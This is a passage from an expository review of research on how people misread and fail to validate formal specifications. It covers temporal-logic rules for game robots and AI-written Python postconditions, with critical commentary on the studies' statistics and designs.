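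They also cannot rule out slips. Gordon argues that the mistakes linked to language are among the most common, which random slips would not explain, but slips need not be random. For *An Empirical Study of Errors in Translating Natural Language into Logic*, Barker-Plummer, Cox and colleagues (2008) collected 148,681 wrong translations by 11,925 students, all from one exercise in translating 20 sentences into ordinary, non-temporal logic. For the sentence "At least one of a, c, and e is a cube", 758 answers gave a formula about a, b and c. Presumably the students knew that "c and e" does not mean "b and c" and had just continued the alphabet after "a".

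The same collection contains better evidence that wording causes errors, because it includes sentences that are worded differently but share a logical form. "If a is a tetrahedron then it is in front of d" and "a is a tetrahedron only if it is in front of b" both translate as "if-then", with "tetrahedron" on the left. Some students wrote "if and only if" instead, a mistake that made up 12% of the wrong answers that Barker-Plummer and colleagues analysed for the first sentence and 58% for the second. Word order also mattered. In "c is to the right of a, provided it is small", the condition comes last in English but first in the formula. For sentences like this, 66% of wrong answers reversed the two halves, compared with 43% for sentences where English and logic share an order. That difference is only just statistically significant, and students who confuse "if" with "if and only if" may account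 for part of it.

Language seems to explain a larger share of the researchers' mistakes (80%) than of the students' (48%). Experienced people may have fewer wrong ideas about the operators, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes comes from English. The gap could also be due to chance, since there were only 40 mistakes in all. Neither Gordon nor the original team knew how many participants had learned English as a second language, and unstated meanings are among the hardest parts of a second language to master.

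### Reasoning with "if" and "not"

Psychologists had evidence of trouble with conditionals long before anyone studied LTL. In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task, which uses four cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show:

A, K, 2, 7

In the Wason selection task, people see one side of each of several cards, including an A, a 2 and a 7. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The correct choice is the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Turning over the 2 is pointless, since either a vowel or a consonant on the other side would fit the rule. In early experiments, 46% of people chose the A and the 2, 33% chose the A alone, and only 4% got it right. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection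 Task*, pooled hundreds of later experiments and confirmed that people tend to overlook the card that could prove the rule false. An overseer who validates a formula has a similar job, because one bad trace is enough to reject it. Overlooking such a trace is one possible source of affirmation bias, the tendency to accept a specification whether or not it is right.

Many of the wrong choices may involve little reasoning. The rule mentions vowels and even numbers, and people pick the cards that show a vowel and an even number. Psychologists call this matching bias, and they test for it by adding a "not" to the rule. If the rule is "if there is a vowel on one side, there is not an even number on the other", the 2 can break it and the 7 cannot. The right answer is then the A and the 2, so people can get it right just by matching.

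The subject matter of the rule also affects how well people reason about it. In one early experiment, 10 of 16 people solved a version of the problem with realistic content, while 2 of another 16 solved an abstract version.

These participants were mostly untrained and worked in English. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1998) describes four studies of whether computer scientists make the same errors when they read formal notation. The studies had 120 participants in total, all of whom knew Z, a specification language built on set theory and logic. There were 72 academic staff, 26 students and 22 people who worked in industry. They had used Z for 4.6 years on average, and 110 had studied formal logic. They worked unsupervised and with no time limit.

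The study of conditionals had 40 participants. Each saw 16 short specifications, together with a fact and four possible conclusions, one of which was that nothing follows. Half the participants had rules about colours and shapes. The other half had rules about realistic programs, such as this one for a nuclear reactor:

coolertemp > Maxtemp → ¬(reactor_status = Ok)

In words, if the temperature is above the maximum, the program does not report that all is well. There are four kinds of question about such a rule, and the first column lists their traditional names. The percentages cover all the rules in the study.

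| Inference | The reader learns that | What follows | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | the temperature is too high | the report is not "Ok" | 98% |
| Modus tollens | the report is "Ok" | the temperature is not too high | 83% |
| Denying the antecedent | the temperature is not too high | nothing, though "the report is Ok" is tempting | 85% |
| Affirming the consequent | the report is not "Ok" | nothing, though "the temperature is too high" is tempting | 73% |

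The paper's summary appears to swap two labels. It gives the 85% to affirming the consequent and the 73% to denying the antecedent, but affirming the consequent is the hardest of the four in both the paper's discussion and its statistical model.

On the worst version of that question, 45% of one group drew the false conclusion. Overall, participants given realistic rules got 90% right, and those given abstract rules about colours and shapes got 79% right. Vinter and colleagues saw signs of matching bias in the abstract group. In the realistic group they saw signs of belief bias, which means judging a conclusion by whether it sounds plausible. They warn that meaningful names don't always help, because in their other studies the abstract group did better on many of the tasks.

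In one task in their small pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Teams often rely on a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed, but a second reviewer won't catch an error that everybody makes.

These errors are less clearly failures of reasoning. If a reader takes the arrow to mean "if and only if", both fallacies become valid inferences, and the reader has reasoned correctly from a misunderstood rule. Modus tollens is a cleaner test because it is valid on either reading. Participants still got 17% of those questions wrong, compared with 2% for modus ponens. They seem to have trouble working backwards from a "not", which misreading the arrow doesn't explain.

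Formal notation may help people avoid some reasoning errors, however, depending on the logical words involved. Vinter and colleagues studied different words in separate 1997 papers. *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* reported that many everyday errors with "all" and "some" carried over into Z. *Conditional reasoning in language and logic* reported that errors with "if" carried over "under certain circumstances". *A study of disjunctive and conjunctive reasoning in formal logic* reported that few errors with "and" and "or" carried over, and the formal notation seemed to help. But the studies compared computer scientists with the general population in older experiments on English, and Vinter and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' background could explain the better results.

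The card task and the questions about conditionals are also limited as evidence about temporal logic, because neither required anyone to track a trace through many states. They may help to explain why people approve a rule without seeing its consequences, but they do not explain why someone omits a G or thinks that F refers to the first occurrence of an event.

### Requirements that readers interpret differently

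Both explanations so far assume that the English sentence has one right translation. Fischbach and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* They asked 104 people who work with software requirements to interpret 12 conditional sentences each, which gave 1,248 answers.

Take the requirement "if a person is near, the robot stops". It is clear what should happen when a person is near. The dispute is about the rest of the time. If a person's presence is merely sufficient, the robot may also stop for other reasons, and the formula is:

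G(near → stop)

If it is also necessary, the robot may stop only when somebody is near. The formula then needs a two-way arrow, which makes both sides true together or false together:

G(near ↔ stop)

A robot that stops at an empty crossing satisfies the first formula but violates the second. The practitioners surveyed split almost evenly between the two readings. They treated the condition as only sufficient in 51% of answers and as also necessary in 46.9%.

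They also disagreed about timing. "The robot stops" might mean in the same state, in the next one or at some later point, and LTL has a different formula for each. The word "while" was clear to them, but "if" and "when", which requirements writers probably use most, were not.

English was not the first language of 94.2% of the practitioners, and native speakers might agree more often. But many engineering teams work in a second language, as Gordon also points out, so the sample may be closer to ordinary practice than a class of native speakers.

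Ambiguity of this kind probably explains few of the errors in the catalogue. Among the 40 wrong formulas that Gordon reanalysed, the original team had marked only one as a correct translation of a reading they had not intended. But specialists had tried to make those sentences clear and then revised them, and few working requirements get that much care. Participants in an experiment are also scored against an answer key, which reviewers of a real robot don't have. Two reviewers may both understand G(near → stop) perfectly and still disagree about whether it is the right rule.

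Software that translates requirements has similar difficulties. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes two requirements that GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, translated wrongly. In one, the model missed timing that the sentence left implicit. In the other, about a pair of inertial navigation units, it translated "unless" as a simple "not", when the sentence meant that something holds until a condition occurs. Two examples are weak evidence, but Gordon expected such errors, since language models also have trouble with unstated meaning and with time.

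### What each explanation implies about remedies

If people misread logic because of unstated meaning, they need to learn to notice what English implies without stating. Gordon proposes teaching engineers about these effects directly, because such lessons help people who are learning a foreign language. This hasn't been tested, but a test would be fairly easy. Researchers could teach half a class about "and then" and habitual sentences, and count the missing operators afterwards. Designers could instead change the notation to include the meaning people leave unstated, as the hardware language PSL does with its delayed "if-then". But people who do mean "at the same moment" could then get the wrong formula.

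If the trouble lies in reasoning, clearer wording should help only in part, and some evidence supports this. In the card task, a 7 indirectly shows "not an even number", but a card could show those words instead. Earlier experiments found that matching bias disappears when the negation is spelled out. When Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008) ran the comparison again, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

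Rewriting the formula may do more. Vinter and colleagues built a statistical model from their data that predicts how likely a reader is to draw the right conclusion. They apply it to a missile system with this rule:

current ≠ target → report = Miss

The report reads "Hit", and the reader has to conclude that the missile is at its target. This is modus tollens, and the model gives an expert a 4.4% chance of failing. The report can only be "Hit" or "Miss", so an engineer can turn the rule round without changing its meaning:

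report = Hit → current = target

Reaching the same conclusion now requires only modus ponens, and the expert's predicted chance of failing drops to 0.5%. By the model's figures, a novice's chance drops from about 21% to 3%. If the original rule uses single letters instead of meaningful names, the novice fails about 40% of the time.

These predictions deserve some caution. The model correctly predicts whether an answer was right in 88% of cases, but roughly 85% of the answers were right, so a model that always predicted success would do almost as well. The authors also fitted and checked the model on the same data. And turning a rule round makes one question easier but another harder. A reader who knows that the missile is off target, and wants to know what the report will be, now needs modus tollens, whereas the old version needed only modus ponens. No single wording suits every question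 an overseer might ask, which is an argument for software that works out the consequences on request.

Neither a better notation nor a course in logic will resolve an ambiguous requirement, because only the person who wrote it knows what was meant. Fischbach and colleagues advise writers to also state what happens when the condition is false. "If a person is near, the robot stops; otherwise it keeps moving" means something different from "if a person is near, the robot stops; otherwise it may stop or keep moving", and a reader with no training can see the difference. Formal logic is useful here because an engineer cannot write the formula without choosing between → and ↔, but the choice may still be wrong unless the engineer asks the writer.

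## Can people tell whether a rule will keep a robot safe?

Researchers can mark answers right or wrong in an experiment on validation only if nobody disputes what the rule is for. Two experiments at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory therefore used simple games, in which each rule was supposed to make a robot win. The researchers could work out in advance whether it would, and then score every participant's verdict.

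Robot designers still rely on people to make such judgments. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a system that translates a person's instructions into LTL and plans the robot's behaviour from the formula. The plan is correct only relative to the formula, so a person has to check that the formula matches the instructions.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults from an MIT volunteer pool open to the general public and from formal methods research groups other than their own. Participants first learned the game's rules and the STL notation, and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases chosen at random from a set of 60.

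Each case consisted of a map and a rule for the blue team's robots. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home, which is a liveness requirement, and avoid the red team's robots, which is a safety requirement. The red robots never moved, and some maps had none. Participants had to decide whether blue would win with every plan that satisfied the rule. They could answer that the rule was valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Each right answer earned 67 cents on top of a flat $5, and the best scorer won another $25.

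On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 answers right, or 45%. Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. As a group, participants did better than someone guessing evenly among the three answers, who would get about a third right. But half the rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would score about 50%.

Participants may have rightly accepted or rejected more than 45% of the rules. If a rule allowed a losing plan and a participant answered that no plan could obey it, the answer counted as wrong, even though the participant had rejected a bad rule. For an overseer, this error is much less harmful than approving a bad rule, but the published results do not separate the two.

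### The tendency to approve

Participants were usually right when a rule was valid, by a margin of 0.82 standard deviations. When a rule was invalid because it allowed blue to lose, they were usually wrong, by 1.12 standard deviations. Both effects are large by the usual threshold of 0.8.

Random guessing doesn't explain why participants were mostly right about valid rules but mostly wrong about rules that allowed a loss. With three possible answers, a guesser would be wrong most of the time on both. Siu and colleagues attribute the difference to affirmation bias, which is worrying in an overseer because it produces the wrong answer exactly when a rule is dangerous.

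Siu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the bias. People take longer to process negative information than positive, and they tend to avoid mental effort and prefer things as they are. Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on the first answer that seems good enough, is the explanation that fits the task most closely. A participant who satisfices stops looking after finding one plan that obeys the rule and wins.

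### How one good path leads to approval

An invented example shows how this happens. A robot starts in the corner of a grid, at square (0, 0), and must reach a goal at (9, 9) within 30 steps. In each step it moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. An opponent stands still at (5, 5) and tags the robot if it enters any square where x and y are both from 4 to 6. A tagged robot loses, even if it later reaches the goal.

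An engineer proposes this rule:

F[0,30](x = 9 ∧ y = 9) ∧ G[0,20](¬(4 ≤ x ≤ 6 ∧ 4 ≤ y ≤ 6))

In English, the robot must be at the goal at some point from step 0 to step 30, and it must stay out of the opponent's block from step 0 to step 20.

A reviewer will probably picture the obvious safe route first. The robot goes along the bottom edge to (9, 0), then up the right-hand side, and arrives at step 18. This path satisfies both halves of the rule, and the robot wins. The rule seems to work, so the reviewer approves it.

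But the reviewer has checked only one of the paths that the rule allows. Here are three to compare:

| Path | Does it obey the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Along the bottom edge and up the right-hand side, reaching the goal at step 18 | Yes | Win |
| Diagonally across the grid, entering the opponent's block at step 8 | No | Loss |
| Wait at the start until step 12, walk to (3, 5) by step 20, enter the block at (4, 5) at step 21, then go round the opponent to reach the goal at step 30 | Yes | Loss |

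The slow path makes the rule invalid because the rule stops protecting the robot after step 20, but the robot has until step 30 to finish. Changing 20 to 30 fixes it.

Even a reviewer who looks for trouble can miss this flaw. The most obvious dangerous path runs straight across the middle of the grid, and the rule forbids it, so a reviewer who checks that path will feel reassured. To find the flaw, the reviewer has to imagine a robot wasting time for no reason, which the rule allows but nobody would do on purpose.

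This suggests a second explanation for the verdicts in the experiment. Some participants may have searched for a losing plan, failed to find one and answered "valid". They would have given the same answer as people who stopped at the first winning plan, so the scores alone can't distinguish an incomplete search from a bias towards approval.

Psychologists have found that people consider only one possibility even in much simpler problems. *Reasoning about possibilities* describes an experiment in which participants learned that at least one of two statements was true. One was that Jane was kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV. Participants then learned that Jane was kneeling by the fire, and most said it followed that she was looking at the TV. It doesn't follow, because only the other statement might be true, in which case Jane could be kneeling by the fire without looking at the TV.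 Psychologists disagree about why people make this mistake, but on one account they picture the possibility that fits the new information and don't consider the others.

### Asking people to draw the paths

If people approve rules because they don't explore what the rules allow, making them explore might help. Hurley and colleagues tested this in 2024, taking the idea from active learning, a teaching method in which students do something with the material instead of only reading or listening. They cite a 2014 review of 225 studies in science and engineering courses, which found that students performed better and fewer failed with active learning.

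The 55 participants came mostly from the same volunteer pool. They played a game in which, as in the example above, winning meant reaching a goal within 30 steps and never coming within one square of an opponent. Each participant judged ten pairs of rule and map, this time with only two possible answers, valid and invalid.

The rules used the words ALWAYS, EVENTUALLY, AND, OR and NOT instead of symbols, gave time limits in phrases such as "from time A to time B", and described positions by coordinates. Hurley and colleagues could have written rules about the robot's distance from the goal and the opponents instead, but those would have been trivial to judge because they would nearly have restated the winning conditions.

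A control group of 17 people judged the rules without having to draw anything. Another 34 had to draw paths on the map before they answered. They had to draw three paths that obeyed the rule and won before answering "valid", or one that obeyed the rule and lost before answering "invalid". For 16 of the 34, a program rejected any path that broke the rule. The other 18 received no such feedback. Four more people talked through their reasoning as they worked, and the researchers analysed their results separately.

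| Group | People | Excluded for giving up | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 17 | 4 | 20 minutes | 62% |
| Drawing without feedback | 18 | 3 | 36 minutes | 66% |
| Drawing with feedback | 16 | 1 | 40 minutes | 67% |

The overall score was 65%. All three groups did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent on the task without clearly improving their answers. Hurley and colleagues consider scores between 60% and 70% too low for most practical uses of automation.

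One scoring decision slightly lowered the result for the group with feedback. The program rejected every path that broke the rule, and after three failed attempts in a row, people in this group could give up on the question and guess. The researchers counted these guesses as wrong, whatever the answer. Five people guessed this way, on a total of eight of the group's 160 questions. If half the guesses were right, counting those as correct would add about 2.5 points to the group's score, which was only five points above the control group's.

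### How much the comparison can rule out

The reported test of the difference between the groups contains an error. The test uses a statistic called F, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. One can use F to calculate p, the probability of a result at least this large if the groups don't really differ. Hurley and colleagues report F(2, 42) = 0.0804 and p = 0.453, but an F of 0.0804 gives a p of about 0.92, and a p of 0.453 requires an F of about 0.81.

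A misplaced decimal point would explain most, but not all, of the mismatch. The 42 in brackets would mean that 45 people were in the analysis, but only 43 remained after the exclusions. Recalculating from the published averages and standard deviations gives an F of about 0.4 and a p of about 0.66, which matches neither reported figure. The same pair of numbers appears in the July 2024 preprint, so nobody corrected the mistake before publication. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion, because all these p values are far above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

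The size of the groups matters more. After the exclusions, they had 13, 15 and 15 people. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a comparison of two groups needs 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, which is half a standard deviation. In this experiment, that is about 7.5 percentage points, and groups of 15 have only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference that size.

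The group with feedback scored five points higher than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points worse to about 16 points better. A dramatic improvement is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one, so the result doesn't show that drawing paths fails to help.

The exclusions add some uncertainty. Hurley and colleagues decided after the experiment who had given up, using different criteria for each group. In the control group, they excluded people who spent less than a minute per question on average. In the drawing groups, the limit was two minutes, and they also excluded people who drew very short, meaningless paths on at least three questions or, in the group with feedback, chose to give up on at least three. These criteria removed four of the 17 control participants and one of the 16 who had feedback. If the excluded people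 would have scored poorly, removing them raised the control group's average the most and made drawing look less useful than it was.

### What the drawn paths show

In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule, even though the instructions asked for paths that obeyed it and such paths always existed. Some paths missed a time limit by one step, while others left out whole parts of the rule. In the group with feedback, the program rejected 108 of the 506 submitted paths, or 21%.

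People who wrongly approved an invalid rule were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who rightly rejected it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it and drew real winning paths, but they missed the losing paths it also allowed. Some of those who rejected the rule supported their answer with a losing path that the rule forbade, which does not show that the rule is invalid.

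This looks like the satisficing that Siu and colleagues suspected, but it doesn't prove that people approved bad rules because they had found good paths. The experiment required them to draw three winning paths before they could answer "valid", so anyone who followed the instructions and approved a bad rule would have drawn good paths anyway. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing paths may narrow people's attention to one part of what a rule allows, which would help explain why the extra work brought so little benefit.

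When a rule was valid, people who drew paths that obeyed it were more likely to judge it correctly. This follows partly from the study's design, so it is less informative than it seems. Every path that obeys a valid rule wins, so anyone who wrongly rejected a valid rule and supplied a losing path must have drawn one that broke the rule.

A few participants found a better strategy. One imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and was trying to get tagged. If the rule made that impossible, the participant then checked whether the robot could fail to reach the goal within 30 steps. This approach quickly exposes the flaw in the example above, because a robot trying to get tagged only has to wait until the rule stops protecting it at step 20. Six participants explicitly described some idea of safety and liveness in their comments, though Hurley and colleagues don't report whether these six scored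 higher than the rest.

Fourteen others expressed confusion or frustration with the task, using words such as "overwhelming" and "mind boggling". Eight of them had drawn paths without feedback, five were in the control group and only one had received feedback. Feedback may make the task more bearable even if it doesn't improve the answers.

Hurley and colleagues also suggest that software could generate paths that only just obey the rule and show them to the reviewer.

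### Does the tendency to approve appear elsewhere?

The affirmation bias did not clearly recur in 2024. Whether a rule was valid or invalid had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. As with drawing, this does not rule out an effect. If half the ten rules were valid, an analysis of 430 answers would reliably detect a gap in accuracy of about 13 percentage points between valid and invalid rules, but not a much smaller one.

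The change has several possible explanations. The introduction to the 2024 experiment showed participants clearly how the robot could lose, which may have prompted them to look for losses. The drawing groups also had to draw three paths to approve a rule but only one to reject it. Nobody checked the paths, so a participant who wanted to finish quickly had a reason to answer "invalid".

The result is still puzzling for the group with feedback. The program accepted only paths that obeyed the rule, and no such path loses if the rule is valid. People who followed the instructions therefore couldn't have rejected a valid rule, so nearly all of their mistakes should have been approvals of bad ones. Either some people answered "invalid" after drawing a winning path, or the other groups made the opposite mistake and this hid the pattern. The published results don't separate each group's wrong approvals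 from its wrong rejections. That breakdown is the most important missing figure for oversight, because people who score 67% overall could still approve unsafe rules much more than 33% of the time.

Siu and colleagues looked for the same bias in older data by reanalysing the 728 yes-or-no answers to the trace-matching questions of Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by a significant margin, except for traces that did not satisfy the formula in the round where 11 students reasoned aloud. These traces also seemed harder in the round with 57 students. Siu and colleagues see a parallel with their own results.

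The parallel is weaker than it looks, because two specific misconceptions can produce it. People who think that "until" doesn't require its second fact to happen will wrongly accept some traces, but this mistake won't make them wrongly reject any. The same is true of people who read the plain formula "red" as "eventually red". According to the original counts, these two misconceptions account for 54 of the 82 errors the researchers labelled in the matching task. The students may have said yes too often because they misunderstood two features of LTL, rather than because they tended to approve whatever they saw.

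The rules in the 2024 experiment used only "always" and "eventually", so "until" can't explain the mistakes people made there. Better support for a general bias comes from outside temporal logic. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap when programmers judged statements that AI had written about code.

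### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

The scores of 45% in 2023 and 65% in 2024 are not directly comparable, because participants had three answers to choose from in 2023 and two in 2024. Random guessing would have scored 33% in the first experiment and 50% in the second. If people either know the answer or guess evenly among the options, participants knew about 18% of the answers in 2023 and about 30% in 2024, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 12. These figures are only illustrative, since people who lean towards "valid" are not guessing evenly.

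The experiments differed in other ways too. In 2023, participants had to identify why a rule was invalid, while in 2024 they only had to reject it. The 2024 averages leave out people who gave up. The game was also simpler in 2024, since the robot had to reach one place and did not have to bring anything back, but the rules were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols compared with 17 to 49. Some of these differences would raise the 2024 score and others would lower it, and their effects can't be separated.

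### Wording, layout and length

Siu and colleagues had expected people to do better when a rule was easier to read. They showed the rules in three formats: the plain STL formula, an English version with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented, and a decision tree, which is a diagram of branching yes-or-no questions. Machine learning researchers often describe decision trees as easy to interpret.

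The format made no significant difference to the scores. This null result is more informative than the one about drawing, because every participant judged many rules. The experiment produced 1,860 answers, or about 620 per format if the formats were equally common. A rough calculation that treats the answers as independent suggests that a difference of eight points between two formats would probably have shown up. The English version may have helped a little, but not enough for participants to do the task well.

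Participants liked the English version best, though only by a small margin. Several said it helped to see the symbols' meaning written out. Some found the trees the easiest format, while others found them the hardest. Forgotten notation was probably not the main problem, because the English version replaced every symbol with words and did not produce clearly better scores. Participants seem to struggle to work out what a rule allows, and that task is the same in any format. In the invented example, "from step 0 to step 20" is clear English, but the flaw is as easy to miss as it is in symbols.

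Longer and more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder either, although there was a slight trend in that direction. Length may still matter, because even the longest rules in the 2023 experiment were short. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". The 2024 experiment used longer rules and also found no significant effect. Its hardest question, which only 32% of people answered correctly, contained a NOT, but scores on other questions with a NOT were ordinary. Four participants complained about nested conditions. Ten questions were too few to establish which features make a rule hard to judge.

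More education and greater familiarity with formal methods predicted higher scores in 2023. The link with education was not significant when the researchers tested it on its own, and familiarity accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how participants ranked.

### Confidence when wrong

An organisation could tolerate many mistakes if its reviewers knew when they were unsure, because it could send those rules to someone else. Reviewers would have to be well calibrated, meaning more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In Siu and colleagues' 2023 study, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale after every answer. Their average confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a difference that Siu and colleagues describe as detectable but too small to matter in practice.

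They then separated the 13 people familiar with formal methods from the 49 who were not. They used people's own ratings but lowered some after reading their explanations. Some participants, for instance, had thought that everyday arithmetic counted as formal logic. The 49 unfamiliar people were very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 familiar people were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

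Siu and colleagues, and later Hurley and colleagues, take this to mean that expertise breaks the link between confidence and accuracy, but the data don't establish this. The difference among the unfamiliar people was so small that a test on 13 people would miss a similar one about two times in three. So the familiar group may have been no worse calibrated than everyone else, who were barely calibrated at all. There is stronger evidence that the familiar group was much more confident. A team that trusts its most confident member will therefore tend to trust the person with the most training, whose confidence in a particular verdict is almost no guide to whether it is right.

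The results from 2024 were similar, with none of the three groups significantly more confident when right than when wrong. The group that drew paths without feedback came closest (p = 0.040), but the researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.016 because they ran several tests. Hurley and colleagues think this form of drawing might improve calibration, and a larger experiment could test this. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and the link was stronger for their wrong answers than for their right ones.

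Overconfidence also occurs outside logic. Suh and colleagues cite research in which specialists greatly overestimated their understanding of AI explanation methods they had helped to design.

### From games to real robots

Siu and colleagues do not claim that the scores predict how well people would validate a real robot's rules. Everyone in their experiment was new to the task, including the logicians. Researchers in formal methods usually write specifications or build tools that process them, and they rarely check by hand whether a rule serves its purpose. Participants also lost the same 67 cents whether they approved a bad rule or rejected a good one, whereas an engineer who approves a dangerous rule may lose a job or injure someone. Fear of this might make reviewers more careful.

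Participants also did not know how many of the rules were valid. An engineer usually has some sense of how often a colleague's rules are wrong, and nobody knows how that expectation would interact with affirmation bias. If most rules are fine, reviewers may learn from experience to approve them.

Hurley and colleagues add that their game was abstract and that many participants were complete novices. Only seven people rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3 out of 5. People who know the robot and its surroundings well might do better, because they can draw on failures they have seen. An engineer who remembers a collision late in a run would be more likely to ask why a rule's protection ends at step 20.

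The game's purpose was easy to state, while real instructions, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists", are much vaguer. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people struggle to validate a rule against a simple purpose, they will probably struggle more with a complicated one. But a program could have checked the rules against the game's purpose and found the losing paths that participants missed, so the task resembles real validation only in what the person has to do.

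Finally, each participant attended a single session. Most of the strong evidence for active learning comes from courses that last a semester or more, and studies of single sessions have mixed results. A reviewer who drew paths for months, and learned each time which dangerous paths they had missed, might improve in ways a 40-minute experiment can't detect.

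## Can programmers judge the specifications that AI writes?

In the robot experiments, people judged short rules against the purpose of a simple game. Programmers have a similar job when an AI system writes a program together with a specification of what the program should do. Some researchers hope that checking the specification will let people keep control of code they no longer read. In 2026 a team tested whether programmers can check these specifications.

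### Reviewing a specification instead of the code

AI systems write code faster than people can review it. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Lahiri argues that AI should also translate the user's request into formal specifications. The user would confirm that the specifications match what they meant, and software would check the code against them. The specifications can be as simple as test cases. They can also be statements that the computer checks each time the program runs, or that a verifier proves true for every possible input.

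Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. It could also mean dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. An AI system typically writes code for the first reading without asking.

A postcondition, which is a logical statement that must be true of a program's result when it finishes, can settle which reading is meant. Lahiri's postcondition for the second reading requires that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the original list is in the result. The result [1, 2, 3, 4] does not satisfy it because 2 occurs twice in the original. A user who wanted one copy of each number could see the misunderstanding in two lines, without reading the code.

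Even this postcondition accepts a wrong result, [1, 1, 3, 4], because each number in it occurs only once in the original list. A program could therefore add duplicates, which the user wanted to remove, and still pass. Lahiri wrote the postcondition to separate two readings of the request, which it does, but a reviewer would be wrong to treat it as a full description of the program.

Lahiri regards checking the specification as the main bottleneck, since there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user" (an oracle is a source of right answers). In addition to careful reading, the proposal includes automatic measures of a specification's quality and tools that ask the user about well-chosen examples.

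### One postcondition with two errors

A postcondition can be wrong in two ways. It is incorrect if it rejects a result that is right, and incomplete if it accepts a result that is wrong. (Lahiri calls a specification that never rejects a right result "sound".) Kaufman and Murali, with Yuriy Brun and Madeline Endres, give an example with both errors. A programmer needs a function that takes a list of numbers and a threshold. It should return True if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold, and False otherwise. An AI model writes a one-line postcondition in Python. In logical notation, with "ret" for the function's result and Python's "!=" for "is not equal to", it amounts to:

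ret → (for some i and j in the list: i != j and |i − j| < threshold)

In words, if the result is True, the list must contain two unequal numbers that differ by less than the threshold. Here is how it treats four results when the threshold is 0.5:

| List | Result | Is the result right? | Does the postcondition accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.2 | True | Yes | Yes |
| 1.0, 9.0 | True | No | No |
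| 1.0, 1.2 | False | No | Yes |
| 2.0, 2.0 | True | Yes | No |

The third row shows the completeness error. The postcondition requires nothing when the result is False, so a function that always returned False would satisfy it.

The last row shows the correctness error. The two numbers in the list are 0 apart, so the function should return True. But the condition "i != j" compares the numbers' values rather than their positions, so it discards pairs of equal numbers and the postcondition finds no close pair. To repair both errors, a programmer must replace "if-then" with "if and only if" and compare positions instead of values.

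An incorrect postcondition raises false alarms, and one test on a list with a repeated number would expose this one. An incomplete postcondition lets some wrong outputs pass. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) note in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* that people often consider missed errors more dangerous than false alarms. But false alarms can also do harm, since a programmer who trusts the postcondition may change working code to satisfy it.

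### What the programmers got right and wrong

Kaufman and Murali's team recruited programmers through three large US universities and contacts at software companies. Of the 106 people who submitted the survey, the team kept 86, two thirds of whom were professional developers. Each person judged ten postconditions for short Python functions. Participants saw each function's description and code, with instructions to assume that the code was right. They decided whether each postcondition was correct, and rated their confidence and the postcondition's completeness.

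The team used 26 functions, with one correct and one incorrect postcondition for each. The postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Endres, Lahiri and others had tested in an earlier project. After the team removed answers that took less than 20 seconds, 719 remained.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 and did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect postconditions or between right and wrong verdicts.

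The pattern resembles the affirmation bias in the 2023 robot experiment. Kaufman and Murali suggest that developers may be too ready to accept what AI writes, or that finding a fault in a logical statement may be harder than confirming that it has none. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because AI wrote every postcondition. Comparing these with postconditions written by people would show whether AI authorship matters.

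People also spent less time on the faults they missed, averaging 97 seconds when they accepted an incorrect postcondition and 123 seconds when they rejected one. People who suspected a fault may have spent extra time confirming it, so this difference doesn't show that more time would have led to better answers.

The gap in accuracy was widest for a function that returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. Its correct postcondition was approved by 92% of the people who saw it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed a problem. The incorrect postcondition fails when the first list contains a shared number twice. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1], but the postcondition requires [1, 1].

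The correct postcondition for this function is also a poor safeguard. It requires the result to be sorted, to have no repeats, and to contain only elements that are in both lists. An empty list always meets these conditions, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass. The 92% gave the right answer, because the postcondition never rejects a right result, but the specification they approved also accepts results that leave out some or all of the shared elements.

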